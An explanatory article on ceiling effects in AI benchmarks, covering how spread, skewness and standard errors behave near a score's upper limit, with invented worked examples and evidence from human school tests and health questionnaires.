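# Ceiling effects in AI benchmarks and how to check whether a test still separates the strongest models

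## What a ceiling effect is and how spread and skew are measured

A ceiling effect occurs when many test takers score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show who is better. If half the students get full marks on an exam, for example, their teacher can tell who passed but cannot rank the best students. The same thing happens to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outside evaluators use to compare models.

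A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, adds the condition that researchers have adopted the benchmark as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". Each question or task is called an item, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. A model that answers 470 of 500 items correctly scores 94%.

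Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and its practical limit may be somewhat lower because answer keys can contain mistakes. Some scoring rules have no upper limit. In the third version of EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence in language models, a judging model compares responses in pairs, and the results are used to calculate Elo scores, which are relative ratings like those used in chess. The top score can keep rising as long as new models keep beating old ones.

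A test loses information about the strongest examinees when they reach its ceiling. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), a paper on test theory, illustrates this with a simulation that kept the items fixed and made the population steadily more able, until about a quarter of the examinees answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth, the number of distinct ability estimates fell from about 369 to 43, and the rank correlation that measured how well the test ordered them fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. A differently built scale did no better. Examinees who answer everything correctly have identical data, so no later analysis of their answers can tell them apart.

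A test starts to lose its ability to separate models well before any of them reaches 100%. An item that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help show which model is better. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses a simple formal model in which an item's power to tell models apart depends on the distance between its difficulty and the ability of the best current models. As those models improve, more of the easy items stop separating them, and a 500-item test may have only thirty or forty items that still do.

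### Separation, saturation and stagnation

A benchmark separates two models if their scores differ by more than measurement error, the part of a score due to chance. It should do this across the full range of ability, telling weak, middling and strong models apart, and also at the top, telling the strongest models from each other. A benchmark can do the first very well and fail at the second, and most of the confusion about ceiling effects comes from mistaking evidence about one for evidence about the other.

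How many models count as "the strongest" is a matter of convention. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the top five by score. They argue that using fewer can make the estimates unstable, and that using more would mix current models with older ones.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its strongest models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, a 500-item test has stagnated if the top five models score between 50% and 52%. The gap from first to last is well within chance error, but about half the items remain unsolved, and a new kind of model could separate the scores again. The distinction is harder to make in practice because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached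 as the ceiling, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. They concede that good estimates of the true ceiling are rare.

Both terms are narrower than score compression, which means any narrowing of the differences between scores, whether because scores have reached the top of the scale, the models have become alike, or their training data contained the questions. Saturation is also different from reaching human level, since models may pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation can be good news, because models bunched at the ceiling of a valid test may simply have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out.

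### Measures of spread, asymmetry and chance error

Take *m* models with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and mean score *x̄*. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of a score from that mean. To get it, square each model's distance from the mean, average the squares and take the square root:

SD = √[ Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*m* − 1) ]

Dividing by *m* − 1 is the usual choice for a sample. Dividing by *m* gives a slightly smaller figure, written σ. With only ten models, the choice changes the second decimal place of some results below.

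The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = SD / *x̄*

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation (SD) divided by the mean, so it expresses spread as a fraction of the typical score. An easy test therefore gets a lower CV than a hard one with the same spread in points. For example, an SD of 4 gives a CV of 0.20 when the mean is 20 and 0.05 when the mean is 80. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a proposal for grading benchmarks, calculates its discriminability score by multiplying the CV by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two percentage points. It treats a result above 0.4 as good differentiation and one below 0.2 as minimal.

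The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile of the scores:

IQR = *Q*₃ − *Q*₁

The interquartile range covers only the middle half of the models, so one very weak model has little effect on it, but it also does not reflect how scores are spread above the 75th percentile. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a similar grading scheme, combines overall spread with the score differences between pairs of models.

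Skewness measures asymmetry. The textbook chapter *Distribution shape measures* gives the most common version, which takes each score's distance from the mean in units of σ, cubes it and averages the cubes:

*g*₁ = (1/*m*) Σ[(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) / σ]³

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives great weight to scores far from the mean. The result is negative when most scores are high with a tail of low ones, as expected on an easy test, and positive in the reverse case. An adjusted version for small samples multiplies *g*₁ by √[*m*(*m* − 1)]/(*m* − 2), which makes it about 19% larger for ten models. MathWorld lists several other definitions, including one that uses only the quartiles, so a skewness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

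The CV, the IQR and skewness all describe the scores of a set of models, but none of them accounts for the number of items on the test. That number can be small. The original EQ-Bench (Paech, 2023), for example, had 60 questions. Accounting for the number of items requires a fourth quantity.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for items marked simply right or wrong:

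SE = √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ]

The reasoning behind it treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For the gap between models A and B, square the two standard errors, add them and take the root:

SE(A − B) = √[ SE(A)² + SE(B)² ]

An analyst then divides the gap by this figure. If the result exceeds 1.96, the gap is statistically significant at the conventional 95% level, and the benchmark has separated the two models.

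A two-point gap may or may not exceed that threshold. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, warns that a gap of this size is often within the noise even on a few thousand items. This holds for scores near the middle of the scale, where the difference between 50% and 52% is about 1.3 standard errors on 2,000 items and 2.0 on 5,000. Near the top of the scale, *p*(1 − *p*) is smaller, so the same gap spans more standard errors.

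Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets every question right on a 20-item test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true accuracy were known with certainty. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For small tests, they recommend other intervals, such as the Wilson score interval, which does not shrink to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

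*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider universe. The formula above applies to accuracy on the wider universe, which is usually what people care about, because they want to know how a model will do on questions beyond the 500 in the benchmark.

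### Two invented tests

Suppose that ten models take Test A, which has 500 items, and ten models take Test B, which has 5,000.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 5,000 |
| Scores (%) | 41, 55, 63, 72, 80, 88, 94, 95, 95, 96 | 84, 85, 86, 87, 88, 89, 90, 92, 94, 96 |
| Mean | 77.9 | 89.1 |
| Standard deviation | 19.5 | 3.9 |
| CV | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| IQR | 32 | 6 |
| Skewness (*g*₁) | −0.7 | +0.4 |
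| Standard error of the gap between 94 and 96 | 1.38 points | 0.44 points |
| That gap in standard errors | 1.5 | 4.6 |

(The quartiles are the medians of the lower and upper five scores. Software that interpolates between scores gives IQRs of 29.5 and 5.25.)

Test A looks much better than Test B by CV and IQR, because its scores are more than five times as spread out on either measure. The *Benchmark^2* formula gives about 0.23 for A and 0.04 for B, which puts B well inside the "minimal" band. Calling Test A better is reasonable over the full range of scores. A model at 55% on Test A is plainly weaker than one at 80%, whereas Test B cannot separate even its two lowest scorers, at 84 and 85, which are only 1.4 standard errors apart.

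The comparison between the two tests reverses among the top four models. On Test A, the widest gap between these models is from 94% to 96%. With 500 items, the standard errors of those scores are 1.06 and 0.88 points, and the standard error of their difference is 1.38. The two-point gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, which falls short of the threshold. The other gaps are smaller and also fall short, so Test A cannot separate its top four. On Test B, the same two scores are 4.6 standard errors apart. The gaps from 92% to 94% and from 90% to 92% are 3.9 and 3.5 standard errors, so Test B puts its top four in a definite order.

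A new model would have to answer 491 of Test A's 500 items correctly (98.2%) to be separated from the 96% leader, which means making nine errors rather than the leader's twenty. On Test B, a score of about 96.8% would be enough.

Skewness does better than the other two statistics because its negative value for Test A correctly indicates that scores are bunched at the high end. But it cannot show whether the bunched models are separable. If Test A had 5,000 items and the same ten scores, the CV, IQR and skewness would not change, but the gap between 94 and 95 would become 2.2 standard errors and the gap between 95 and 96 would become 2.4, leaving only the two models tied at 95 unseparated. If Test B had only 500 items, the gap between its scores of 94 and 96 would fall to 1.5 standard errors, again with no change in the three statistics.

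A second problem, besides the number of items, is that weak models dominate the measures of spread, so these measures can mislead about the top of the group. In Test A the three lowest scorers account for about 62% of the squared distances from the mean. Dropping the weakest model lowers the CV from 0.25 to 0.19, although the top scores haven't changed. Computing the CV for the top five alone doesn't fix the problem in this example. It gives 0.034 for A and 0.031 for B, because A's fifth model, at 88, scores well below the other four. Comparing only first place with fifth would mislead for the same reason, since that gap is 4.7 standard errors on Test A.

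Two refinements could change these figures. Miller recommends comparing models question by question where the records exist, because two models that miss the same items share part of their chance error. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the gap between 94 and 96 on Test A would rise to about 2.0 standard errors, right at the threshold, but the one-point gaps would still fall below it. Accounting for items that come in groups would have the opposite effect. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that this correction roughly tripled the standard error. If the items on Test B were as closely related, its gap would shrink from 4.6 standard errors to about 1.5, and it would no longer separate the top models better than Test A.

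People who rely on benchmarks mostly need them to separate the strongest models. A buyer choosing between two leading models gains nothing from a test that is good only at identifying weak ones, and may pay more for a model that scored 96 but is no better than one that scored 94. Someone tracking progress can mistake a flat line at 96% for a slowdown when the test has no questions hard enough to show further gains. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped three widely used tests from version 4.0 of its index because the top models had largely mastered them. The top three models on the new index scored 51, 49 and 48, which left plenty of room for higher scores, although the gaps between them may not exceed measurement error. Risk evaluators need this separation even more, because they want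 to know whether the newest model can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not, and those two models usually both score near the top.

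## What theory predicts for scores near the top of a bounded scale

Test theorists studying human examinees explained in the mid-20th century why scores bunch up below a ceiling. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, showed that the relationship between a test score and the ability behind it depends on how difficult the items are and how strongly they correlate. *Properties of Test Scores Expressed as Functions of the Item Parameters*, an early report from the Educational Testing Service, concludes that this relationship is never a straight line, so equal steps in ability don't produce equal steps in score. Near the top of the scale, the steps in score become very small, which affects every statistic in the previous section.

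### From ability to score

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place test takers and items on one scale. The simplest member is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to language models that mark students' answers. It makes the probability of a correct answer, *p*, depend only on ability minus difficulty:

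*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), by about 2.72. Suppose for now that all *n* items on a test are equally difficult, so *p* is also the expected score on the whole test.

Differentiating the formula gives the slope of the curve, meaning how much the expected score rises for a small increase in ability:

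slope = *p*(1 − *p*)

The standard error of the score, from the previous section, is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. Both quantities shrink as *p* approaches 1, but the slope shrinks faster, because the standard error contains only the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). Between a score of 50% and a score of 99%, the slope falls by a factor of 25 and the standard error by a factor of 5. Dividing the standard error by the slope converts it from units of score into units of ability:

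SE(ability) ≈ √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = 1 / √[*n* *p*(1 − *p*)]

Test theorists call the quantity under the last root sign the test information. According to *Information*, a help page for Rasch analysis software, each item contributes *p*(1 − *p*), the contributions add up, and the standard error of ability is one over the square root of the total. For a test of 500 equally difficult items, the formulas give these values:

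| Expected score | Slope | SE of score (points) | Test information | SE of ability | Ability gap needed to separate two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 2.24 | 125 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 1.79 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.97 | 24 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

(The last column is approximate. It assumes that both models have the standard error in their row and that their gap must reach 1.96 standard errors.)

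Suppose two models are one unit of ability apart, and the weaker one's ability equals the items' difficulty. Their expected scores are 50% and 73%. The standard error of the difference is 3.0 points, so the gap is 7.7 standard errors and the test easily separates them. If the items were four units easier, the expected scores would be 98.2% and 99.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, so the test would no longer separate the models, even though the difference in ability is the same. By the same formula, separating them would take 33 items in the middle of the scale and 733 near the top.

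A two-point gap is easier to detect near the top of the scale than in the middle, but a far larger difference in ability is needed to produce one.

On a 500-item test, a model that scores 98.2% makes about nine errors, and one that scores 99.3% makes about three. This one-unit increase in ability removes almost two-thirds of the errors, but the comparison rests on only about a dozen wrong answers. The usual formulas are also less accurate with so few errors. A condition that Bowyer and colleagues give implies that the standard 95% interval on a test of this size extends past 100% when a model makes three errors or fewer.

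A perfect score puts no upper limit on the estimate of a model's ability. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in generated text, describes a case in which all 180 trials had the same outcome, giving a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%. On the logistic curve, 97.9% corresponds to an ability 3.8 units above the items' difficulty and 100% corresponds to infinity, so a model with 180 correct answers out of 180 could be anywhere from 3.8 units upward. Human testing programmes have the same problem. Ho and Yu explain in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions* that some common scoring methods don't define a value for a perfect score, so officials have to choose one by judgment or extrapolation.

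The easy test gives less information about the two models above, and converting percentages to a scale that stretches out the top doesn't recover it, because the chance error stretches along with the gap between the models. Ho and Yu note that standard errors of raw scores are largest in the middle of the scale and smallest at the extremes, while those of ability estimates are smallest in the middle and largest at the extremes. Measured in ability units, the two models are 7.4 standard errors apart in the middle and about 1.6 near the top, almost the same as on the percentage scale.

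### When items differ in difficulty

Real tests mix easy and hard items, which makes the estimate of ability less precise at a given percentage score. For a given score, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the items is largest when every item has the same *p*, so under the Rasch model the standard errors of ability in the table are the smallest possible for a 500-item test. Lord's *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (1952) makes the related point that a test of varied difficulty discriminates less well around any single level of ability than a test whose items all suit that level.

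A test with both easy and hard items covers a wider range of abilities. If half of the 500 items have a difficulty of 0 and the other half a difficulty of 4, a model with an ability of 4 would get about 98% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, for an overall score of 74%. The standard error of its estimated ability would be 0.12, compared with 0.34 if all 500 items were easy. The hard half provides 93% of the information about this model, and the easy half is useful mainly for measuring weaker ones.

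More elaborate IRT models let items differ in discrimination, which is how steeply an item's curve rises. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) finds that steeper items are much more informative when their difficulty is close to the ability of the AI model being tested, but only modestly more informative when it is far away. Making easy questions more discriminating would therefore do little to separate the strongest models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) fits this kind of IRT model to real benchmarks and reports that item information collapses at both extremes of ability, as the theory predicts.

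Faulty answer keys can put a test's practical ceiling below 100%, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that ambiguous tasks also have a limit that no model can exceed. A lowered ceiling makes a test look more informative than it is. If 25 of 500 items have wrong keys and good models always miss them, a model that scores 94% has answered 470 of the 475 sound items correctly, or 98.9%. The model appears to have six points of headroom, but its 98.9% on sound items puts it in the bottom row of the table.

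### Limits on the coefficient of variation and the interquartile range

The CV has a mathematical maximum that falls as scores rise. Write scores as fractions between 0 and 1, with mean *m*. Mestdagh (2017), in the supplement to *Sidelining the Mean*, finds the largest possible variance by a simple argument. Take any two scores that are both strictly between 0 and 1 and move them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The mean stays the same, and it is always possible to choose the directions so that the variance increases. Repeat this until no more than one score lies between the limits. For a large set of scores the variance is then *m*(1 − *m*), and dividing its square root by the mean gives

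CV ≤ √[(1 − *m*)/*m*]

The largest possible coefficient of variation (CV) is 2 when the mean score is 20%, 1 at 50%, 0.5 at 80%, 0.23 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. A low CV on an easy test is therefore partly due to the high mean. A high mean can also make a fixed threshold impossible to reach. The discriminability score in *Benchmark^2* is the CV multiplied by a number no greater than 1. The proposal counts a score of 0.4 as good differentiation, but once the mean of ten or more models passes roughly 87%, no test can reach that score, however many items it has.

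Near the floor, the bias reverses. Scores of 1% and 3% have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.71, while scores of 97% and 99% have a CV of 0.014. With 500 items, the two scores in each pair are 2.3 standard errors apart.

In practice, the coefficient of variation (CV) is well below its maximum, which a set of models reaches only if some score 0% and the rest score 100%. A more realistic case is five models spaced half a unit of ability apart. On a test whose difficulty matches the middle model, their expected scores are 27%, 38%, 50%, 62% and 73%, and the CV is 0.37. On a test four units easier, the same models score 95.3%, 97.1%, 98.2%, 98.9% and 99.3%, and the CV is 0.017, about 22 times smaller. Under the logistic curve, the CV roughly equals the average error rate multiplied by the standard deviation of the models' abilities.

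The IQR also has an upper limit. Mestdagh's result puts it at roughly 4(1 − *m*) when the mean *m* is above about 75%, which is 40 points at a mean of 90%, 20 points at 95% and 4 points at 99%. The IQR reaches this limit only if the bottom quarter of the models share one low score and all the others score 100%. For the five models above, the IQR falls from 24.5 points on the harder test to 1.8 on the easier one.

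Another defect of the CV is that it depends on whether the analyst counts right answers or wrong ones. Two models with accuracies of 98% and 99% have a CV of 0.007, but the CV of their error rates, 2% and 1%, is 0.47, about 66 times as large. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, but the mean falls from 98.5% to 1.5%. Switching from accuracies to error rates does not change the IQR of a set of scores, and it reverses only the sign of their skewness.

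Switching from accuracy to error rate can also change which of two tests looks better. Suppose scores average 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points on one test, and 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points on another. The second test has the larger coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) when it is calculated from accuracy, 0.14 against 0.03, but the first has the larger one when it is calculated from error rate, 0.60 against 0.33. Economists have the same problem when they measure inequality, because they can study either the share of children who are vaccinated or the share who are not. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, call this the consistency problem. They distinguish it from the boundary problem, which is the automatic loss of spread as a mean approaches its limit. Correcting for both can reverse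 a conclusion. In their data on child survival and schooling across countries, a standard relative measure of inequality fell steadily as the averages rose, but when they divided inequality by the maximum possible at each average, it increased as the averages neared their upper limit.

A similar correction exists for the standard deviation. Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, in *Sidelining the Mean*, point out that the CV suits data with a lower limit of zero and no upper limit, such as reaction times or incomes. They propose dividing the standard deviation by the largest value it could take given the mean. For a large set of scores this amounts to

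relative SD = SD / √[*m*(1 − *m*)]

Burdon (2017), in *Short Note*, recommends the same denominator for variables on a scale with fixed bounds. The relative SD is the same for accuracies and error rates. Mestdagh derives that if all the models had the same true accuracy and differed only by luck, their relative SD on a test of *n* items would be about 1/√*n*, whatever that accuracy was. On 500 items that is 0.045. The five models above have a relative SD of 0.37 on the harder test, about eight times the chance level, and 0.11 on the easier one, about two and a half times. The relative SD should fall near the ceiling, because the easier test is less informative, but it falls by a factor of three while the CV falls by a factor of 22.

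Like the CV, though, the relative SD can be high because of a few weak models while the leaders remain tied.

### Why easy tests produce negative skew

If every item has the same probability of success *p*, and examinees differ only by luck, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. Ho and Yu give its skewness as

skewness = (1 − 2*p*) / √[*n* *p*(1 − *p*)]

The skew is negative whenever *p* is above one half, as on any test that examinees find fairly easy, because scores have less room above the average than below it. When the mean is 90%, a score can be at most 10 points above it but up to 90 points below. However, chance alone produces little skew on a long test. With *p* at 0.95, the formula gives −0.18 for 500 items and −0.06 for 5,000.

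Differences in ability skew scores more than chance does. Ho and Yu also use a beta-binomial model, in which the probability of success varies. With 50 items, a mean of 75% and the variation they chose for illustration, the skewness is about −0.86, compared with −0.16 under the plain binomial. The five evenly spaced models show the same effect without any luck. Their abilities are symmetric, and so are their scores on the harder test, but on the easier test their skewness is −0.66 because the curve squeezes the gaps between the strong models more than those between the weak ones. *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured* (1951) warned that the peculiarities of a test's items "may sharply affect the shape" of the score distribution.

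A negative skew therefore indicates that a test is easy for the group that took it, but the test can still separate the strongest members if it has enough items. On the easier test, the top two models are 0.7 standard errors apart with 500 items but would be 3.2 apart with 10,000. Similarly, a very long spelling test of mostly common words would produce a tail of low scores but could still rank the best spellers.

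Ho and Yu go further and argue that skewness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a ceiling effect, which they define as too little precision to support the distinctions users want among high scorers. It is not sufficient, they argue, because a change of scale can produce it. If a formula squeezes one end of a symmetric set of ability estimates and stretches the other, the distribution becomes skewed, but the standard errors at the squeezed end shrink too, so the examinees there are as distinguishable as before. To show that skewness is not necessary, they point to real school tests with symmetric score distributions in which only a few distinct scores cover the top tenth of pupils.

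The ceiling determines the sign of the skew only when the standard deviation is larger than the distance from the mean to the upper limit. Meer and Weeks (2024), in *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments*, prove that skewness cannot exceed 1/*d* − *d*, where *d* is the standard deviation divided by that distance. If *d* is above 1, this limit is negative. Scores that average 95% with a standard deviation of 6 points must therefore have negative skew on any test. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the limit is +2.1 and the skew can be positive or negative. This is how the invented Test B could have a mean of 89% and a skewness of +0.4.

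### How little a few models can reveal

Those limits apply to whole distributions, and a comparison of AI models may involve only five or ten scores. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, reviews a result that statisticians have repeatedly rediscovered. In a sample of *k* values, the size of the moment skewness *g*₁ cannot exceed

(*k* − 2) / √(*k* − 1)

The skewness of five scores cannot exceed 1.5 in absolute value, and the limit for ten scores is about 2.7. A sample reaches the limit when all but one of its values are equal, however far away the other value is. Scores of 97, 97, 97, 97 and 96 have a skewness of −1.5, and so do scores of 97, 97, 97, 97 and 40. The adjusted version for small samples gives about −2.2 for both. Skewness therefore doesn't show whether the weakest model trails by one point or by 57, but the coefficient of variation (CV) and the scores themselves do.

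When a distribution is strongly skewed, the skewness measured in small samples also tends to be too low. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values each from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The distribution's true skewness is about 6.2, but the average across the samples was 2.6.

Then there is sampling error. For *k* values drawn at random from a normal distribution, the standard error of the adjusted skewness is

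√[6*k*(*k* − 1) / ((*k* − 2)(*k* + 1)(*k* + 3))]

which is 0.91 for five values, 0.69 for ten and 0.34 for fifty. With ten models, skewness has to be beyond about ±1.35 before it is clearly different from zero. Test A's adjusted skewness of −0.8 falls well short of that, although its top scores are visibly bunched.

### How the choice of models changes the statistics

Even these standard errors assume a random sample, and nobody draws AI models at random from a population of possible models. Whoever compiles the comparison decides which to include. Suppose that a 500-item benchmark has six current models on its leaderboard, and that the maintainers then add either two old ones or four new versions of the leader that perform exactly as it does:

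| Models included | CV | IQR | Skewness (*g*₁) | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six current models: 86, 89, 91, 93, 95, 96 | 0.04 | 6 | −0.3 | 89 to 96 |
| The same six and two old models: 45, 60 | 0.23 | 21 | −1.2 | 89 to 96 |
| The same six and four more versions of the leader, all at 96 | 0.04 | 5 | −1.0 | all at 96 |

Every row uses the same items and scoring. Adding the two old models makes the CV more than five times as large and the IQR more than three times as large. The benchmark then appears to discriminate much better, although the old models add no information about the leaders. Small models would have the same effect if they scored as low. Adding the four extra versions of the leader hardly changes the CV or the IQR but more than triples the skewness.

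Looking only at the top five models, as Akhtar and colleagues do, keeps the old models from distorting the result, but the near-duplicates still can. Before the new versions arrived, the gap between first and fifth place was 4.2 standard errors. Afterwards it was zero, which makes the benchmark look saturated or stagnant. The five leading models are indeed indistinguishable, but that is because they are nearly the same model, and a harder test would not separate them either.

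The standard error of ability avoids part of this problem. The psychologist Susan Embretson, cited in the 2018 tutorial *test and item information functions in dexter*, noted that in classical test theory a single standard error applies to every score in a particular population, whereas in IRT the standard error varies from score to score but applies across populations. A model at 99% on 500 equally difficult items has a standard error of 0.45 regardless of which other models take the test. However, analysts still have to estimate the items' difficulties from the answers of the models that have taken the test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that estimates based on tens or hundreds of distinct models can be much less precise than those that human testing programmes obtain from large samples of people.

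## What human test scores show about skew and bunching

The checks described so far come from the testing of people, where a single exam can produce hundreds of thousands of scores. The standard error of skewness is about 0.03 for 9,000 examinees, compared with 0.69 for ten AI models. Human data can therefore show how well skewness indicates a ceiling when there is almost no sampling error.

Lord (1954) compared 48 aptitude and achievement tests in *A Survey of Actual Test-Score Distributions With Respect to Skewness and Kurtosis*. Easy tests, which Lord defined as those with an average score above half the maximum, tended to have negatively skewed scores, while harder tests tended to have positively skewed scores, as the binomial model predicts. Ho and Yu report that a later survey of 50 classroom tests confirmed the pattern.

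They also summarise a 1989 survey by Micceri, who gathered 440 distributions of educational and psychological scores, 176 of them from large-scale educational tests. He described 29% as moderately asymmetric and 31% as extremely asymmetric, and he could rule out a normal distribution for all 440. Asymmetry is so common in test scores that it does not by itself show a ceiling.

### Skew and discreteness in state school tests

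Ho and Yu collected 504 score distributions from 14 US state testing programmes, covering reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8 in 2010 and 2011. Each distribution included between about 9,000 and 690,000 pupils. The 174 distributions of raw scores (simple totals of marks) were all negatively skewed, with skewness from −0.09 to −1.67. All the tests were easy by Lord's definition, but some only just, since the lowest average was 55%. An analyst who treated any negative skew as a ceiling effect would have found one in every test, including the one with the 55% average.

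The other 330 distributions contained scale scores, which states derive from the raw scores with IRT methods and use for most reporting. The conversion typically stretches both ends of the scale, which removed most of the negative skew. In Idaho, for example, the median skewness was −0.85 for raw scores and +0.22 for scale scores. Most programmes give the same scale score to every pupil with the same raw score, so the conversion changes the skewness without separating pupils who tied. Skewness also varied far more between states than between grades or subjects within a state, which suggests that it partly reflects how each state calculates its scores.

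Ho and Yu found that visible ceilings showed up better in the discreteness of the scores, meaning how few distinct values the scores take. They measured it in three ways:

- The number of different scores that cover the top 10% of pupils. If 5% of pupils have the highest score and 6% have the next one, the number is two.
- That number as a percentage of all the different scores on the scale. For a normal curve divided into equal steps, from three standard deviations below the mean to three above, it would be about 29%.
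- The distance between the highest and second-highest scores, in standard deviations.

In Texas, the top 10% of pupils were spread over a median of two scores, and in some Texas and New York distributions they all had the same score. The smallest Texas distribution had about 315,000 pupils, so in any Texas distribution where this happened, at least 31,000 pupils shared the top score. The percentages on the second measure were far below 29%.

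Scores can bunch this way even when skewness is near zero, as in the symmetric school tests mentioned earlier. Ho and Yu found 46 distributions with skewness within 0.1 of zero and tails close to those of a normal curve. They plotted six, and in all six a few widely spaced scores covered the top of the range. Many pupils had high scores, which would normally produce negative skew. But the scale also stretched the gaps between those scores, which offset the effect.

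Bunching matters for gifted programmes, which often admit pupils above the 90th, 95th or 96th percentile. In some New York and Texas distributions, all three percentiles were the same score. On the third measure, the gap between a perfect score and a score with one mistake could exceed one standard deviation in eight states and two in three states. Ho and Yu compare this to a difference of 100 to 200 points on the SAT, the US college admissions test. Such a scale makes the best pupils look well separated even though the whole gap depends on one item.

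A discreteness check can reveal a ceiling but cannot rule one out, because two scores may differ by less than the measurement error. On a 50-item test, scores of 48 and 49 are only about 0.6 standard errors apart. A long benchmark has many possible scores near the top, so it can pass the check and still fail to separate its strongest models.

### The 15% rule in health measurement

Health researchers often use a simpler check and report a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents have the maximum score. The rule seems to go back to 1995, when McHorney and Tarlov, in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*, assessed whether five health questionnaires were good enough for doctors to use with individual patients. A questionnaire exceeded their standard if nobody had the best or worst possible score, met it if 1% to 15% did, and failed it if more than 15% did. McHorney and Tarlov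 gave no source or calculation for these bands.

Later studies have often adopted the 15% figure because earlier ones used it, as *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* (2026) does. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* gives the usual reasons for concern about ceilings. The questionnaire probably lacks items for the extreme end of the scale, patients with the top score can't be told apart, and any further improvement in them can't be detected. These are good reasons to avoid a large group at the maximum, but they apply just as well to a limit of 10% or 20%, so the choice of 15% is a convention.

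In addition to the 15% limit, McHorney and Tarlov set a separate standard for precision, which required a reliability of at least 0.90, where 1 means no chance error. Only two scales from the five questionnaires met it. A questionnaire could therefore have few patients at the maximum score and still be too imprecise to tell patients apart.

Counting only exact maximum scores can also miss a ceiling. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* examined a questionnaire about satisfaction with anti-clotting treatment. Only 10.3% of respondents scored the maximum of 75, so the questionnaire passed the 15% rule. But 43.1% scored above 69, too close to the maximum for the questionnaire to detect an improvement in any one of them.

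A second, more detailed questionnaire can show whether a ceiling is hiding real differences. In *Perfect health not so perfect after all* (2025), a study of 2,574 heart patients, 32% had a perfect score on a general health questionnaire, but only 1.7% had the best possible score on one designed for heart disease. Patients with perfect general scores still reported problems on several of the heart items, and analyzing the general questionnaire alone could not have revealed those differences.

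Other researchers use different thresholds, which can give conflicting results. Geerars, Wouda and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Balance Assessment in Stroke Rehabilitation*, treated skewness below −1 as one sign of a ceiling and more than 20% of patients in the top tenth of the scale as another. When patients entered rehabilitation, their scores on a standard balance test were not negatively skewed, yet more than 20% were in the top tenth. Measurements from a body-worn sensor were skewed, but fewer than 4% of patients were at either end of the range. The sensor scale has no fixed limits, so the researchers had to choose a range to define its top tenth.

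### How ceilings distort comparisons

A ceiling also distorts the statistics that researchers use to compare groups. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* illustrates this by capping simulated scores at 33. The cap made the mean too low but affected the median less. The variance was badly wrong, partly because its formula uses the mean. The errors in the mean and variance both affect the coefficient of variation (CV).

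Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, studied how ceiling and floor effects influence common significance tests. They started from a dispute about a psychology experiment. The original study found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness, but a replication found no difference. The original author argued that too many participants in the replication chose the maximum rating for a difference to appear. Researchers who reanalysed the ratings disagreed about how to measure the effect of the ceiling.

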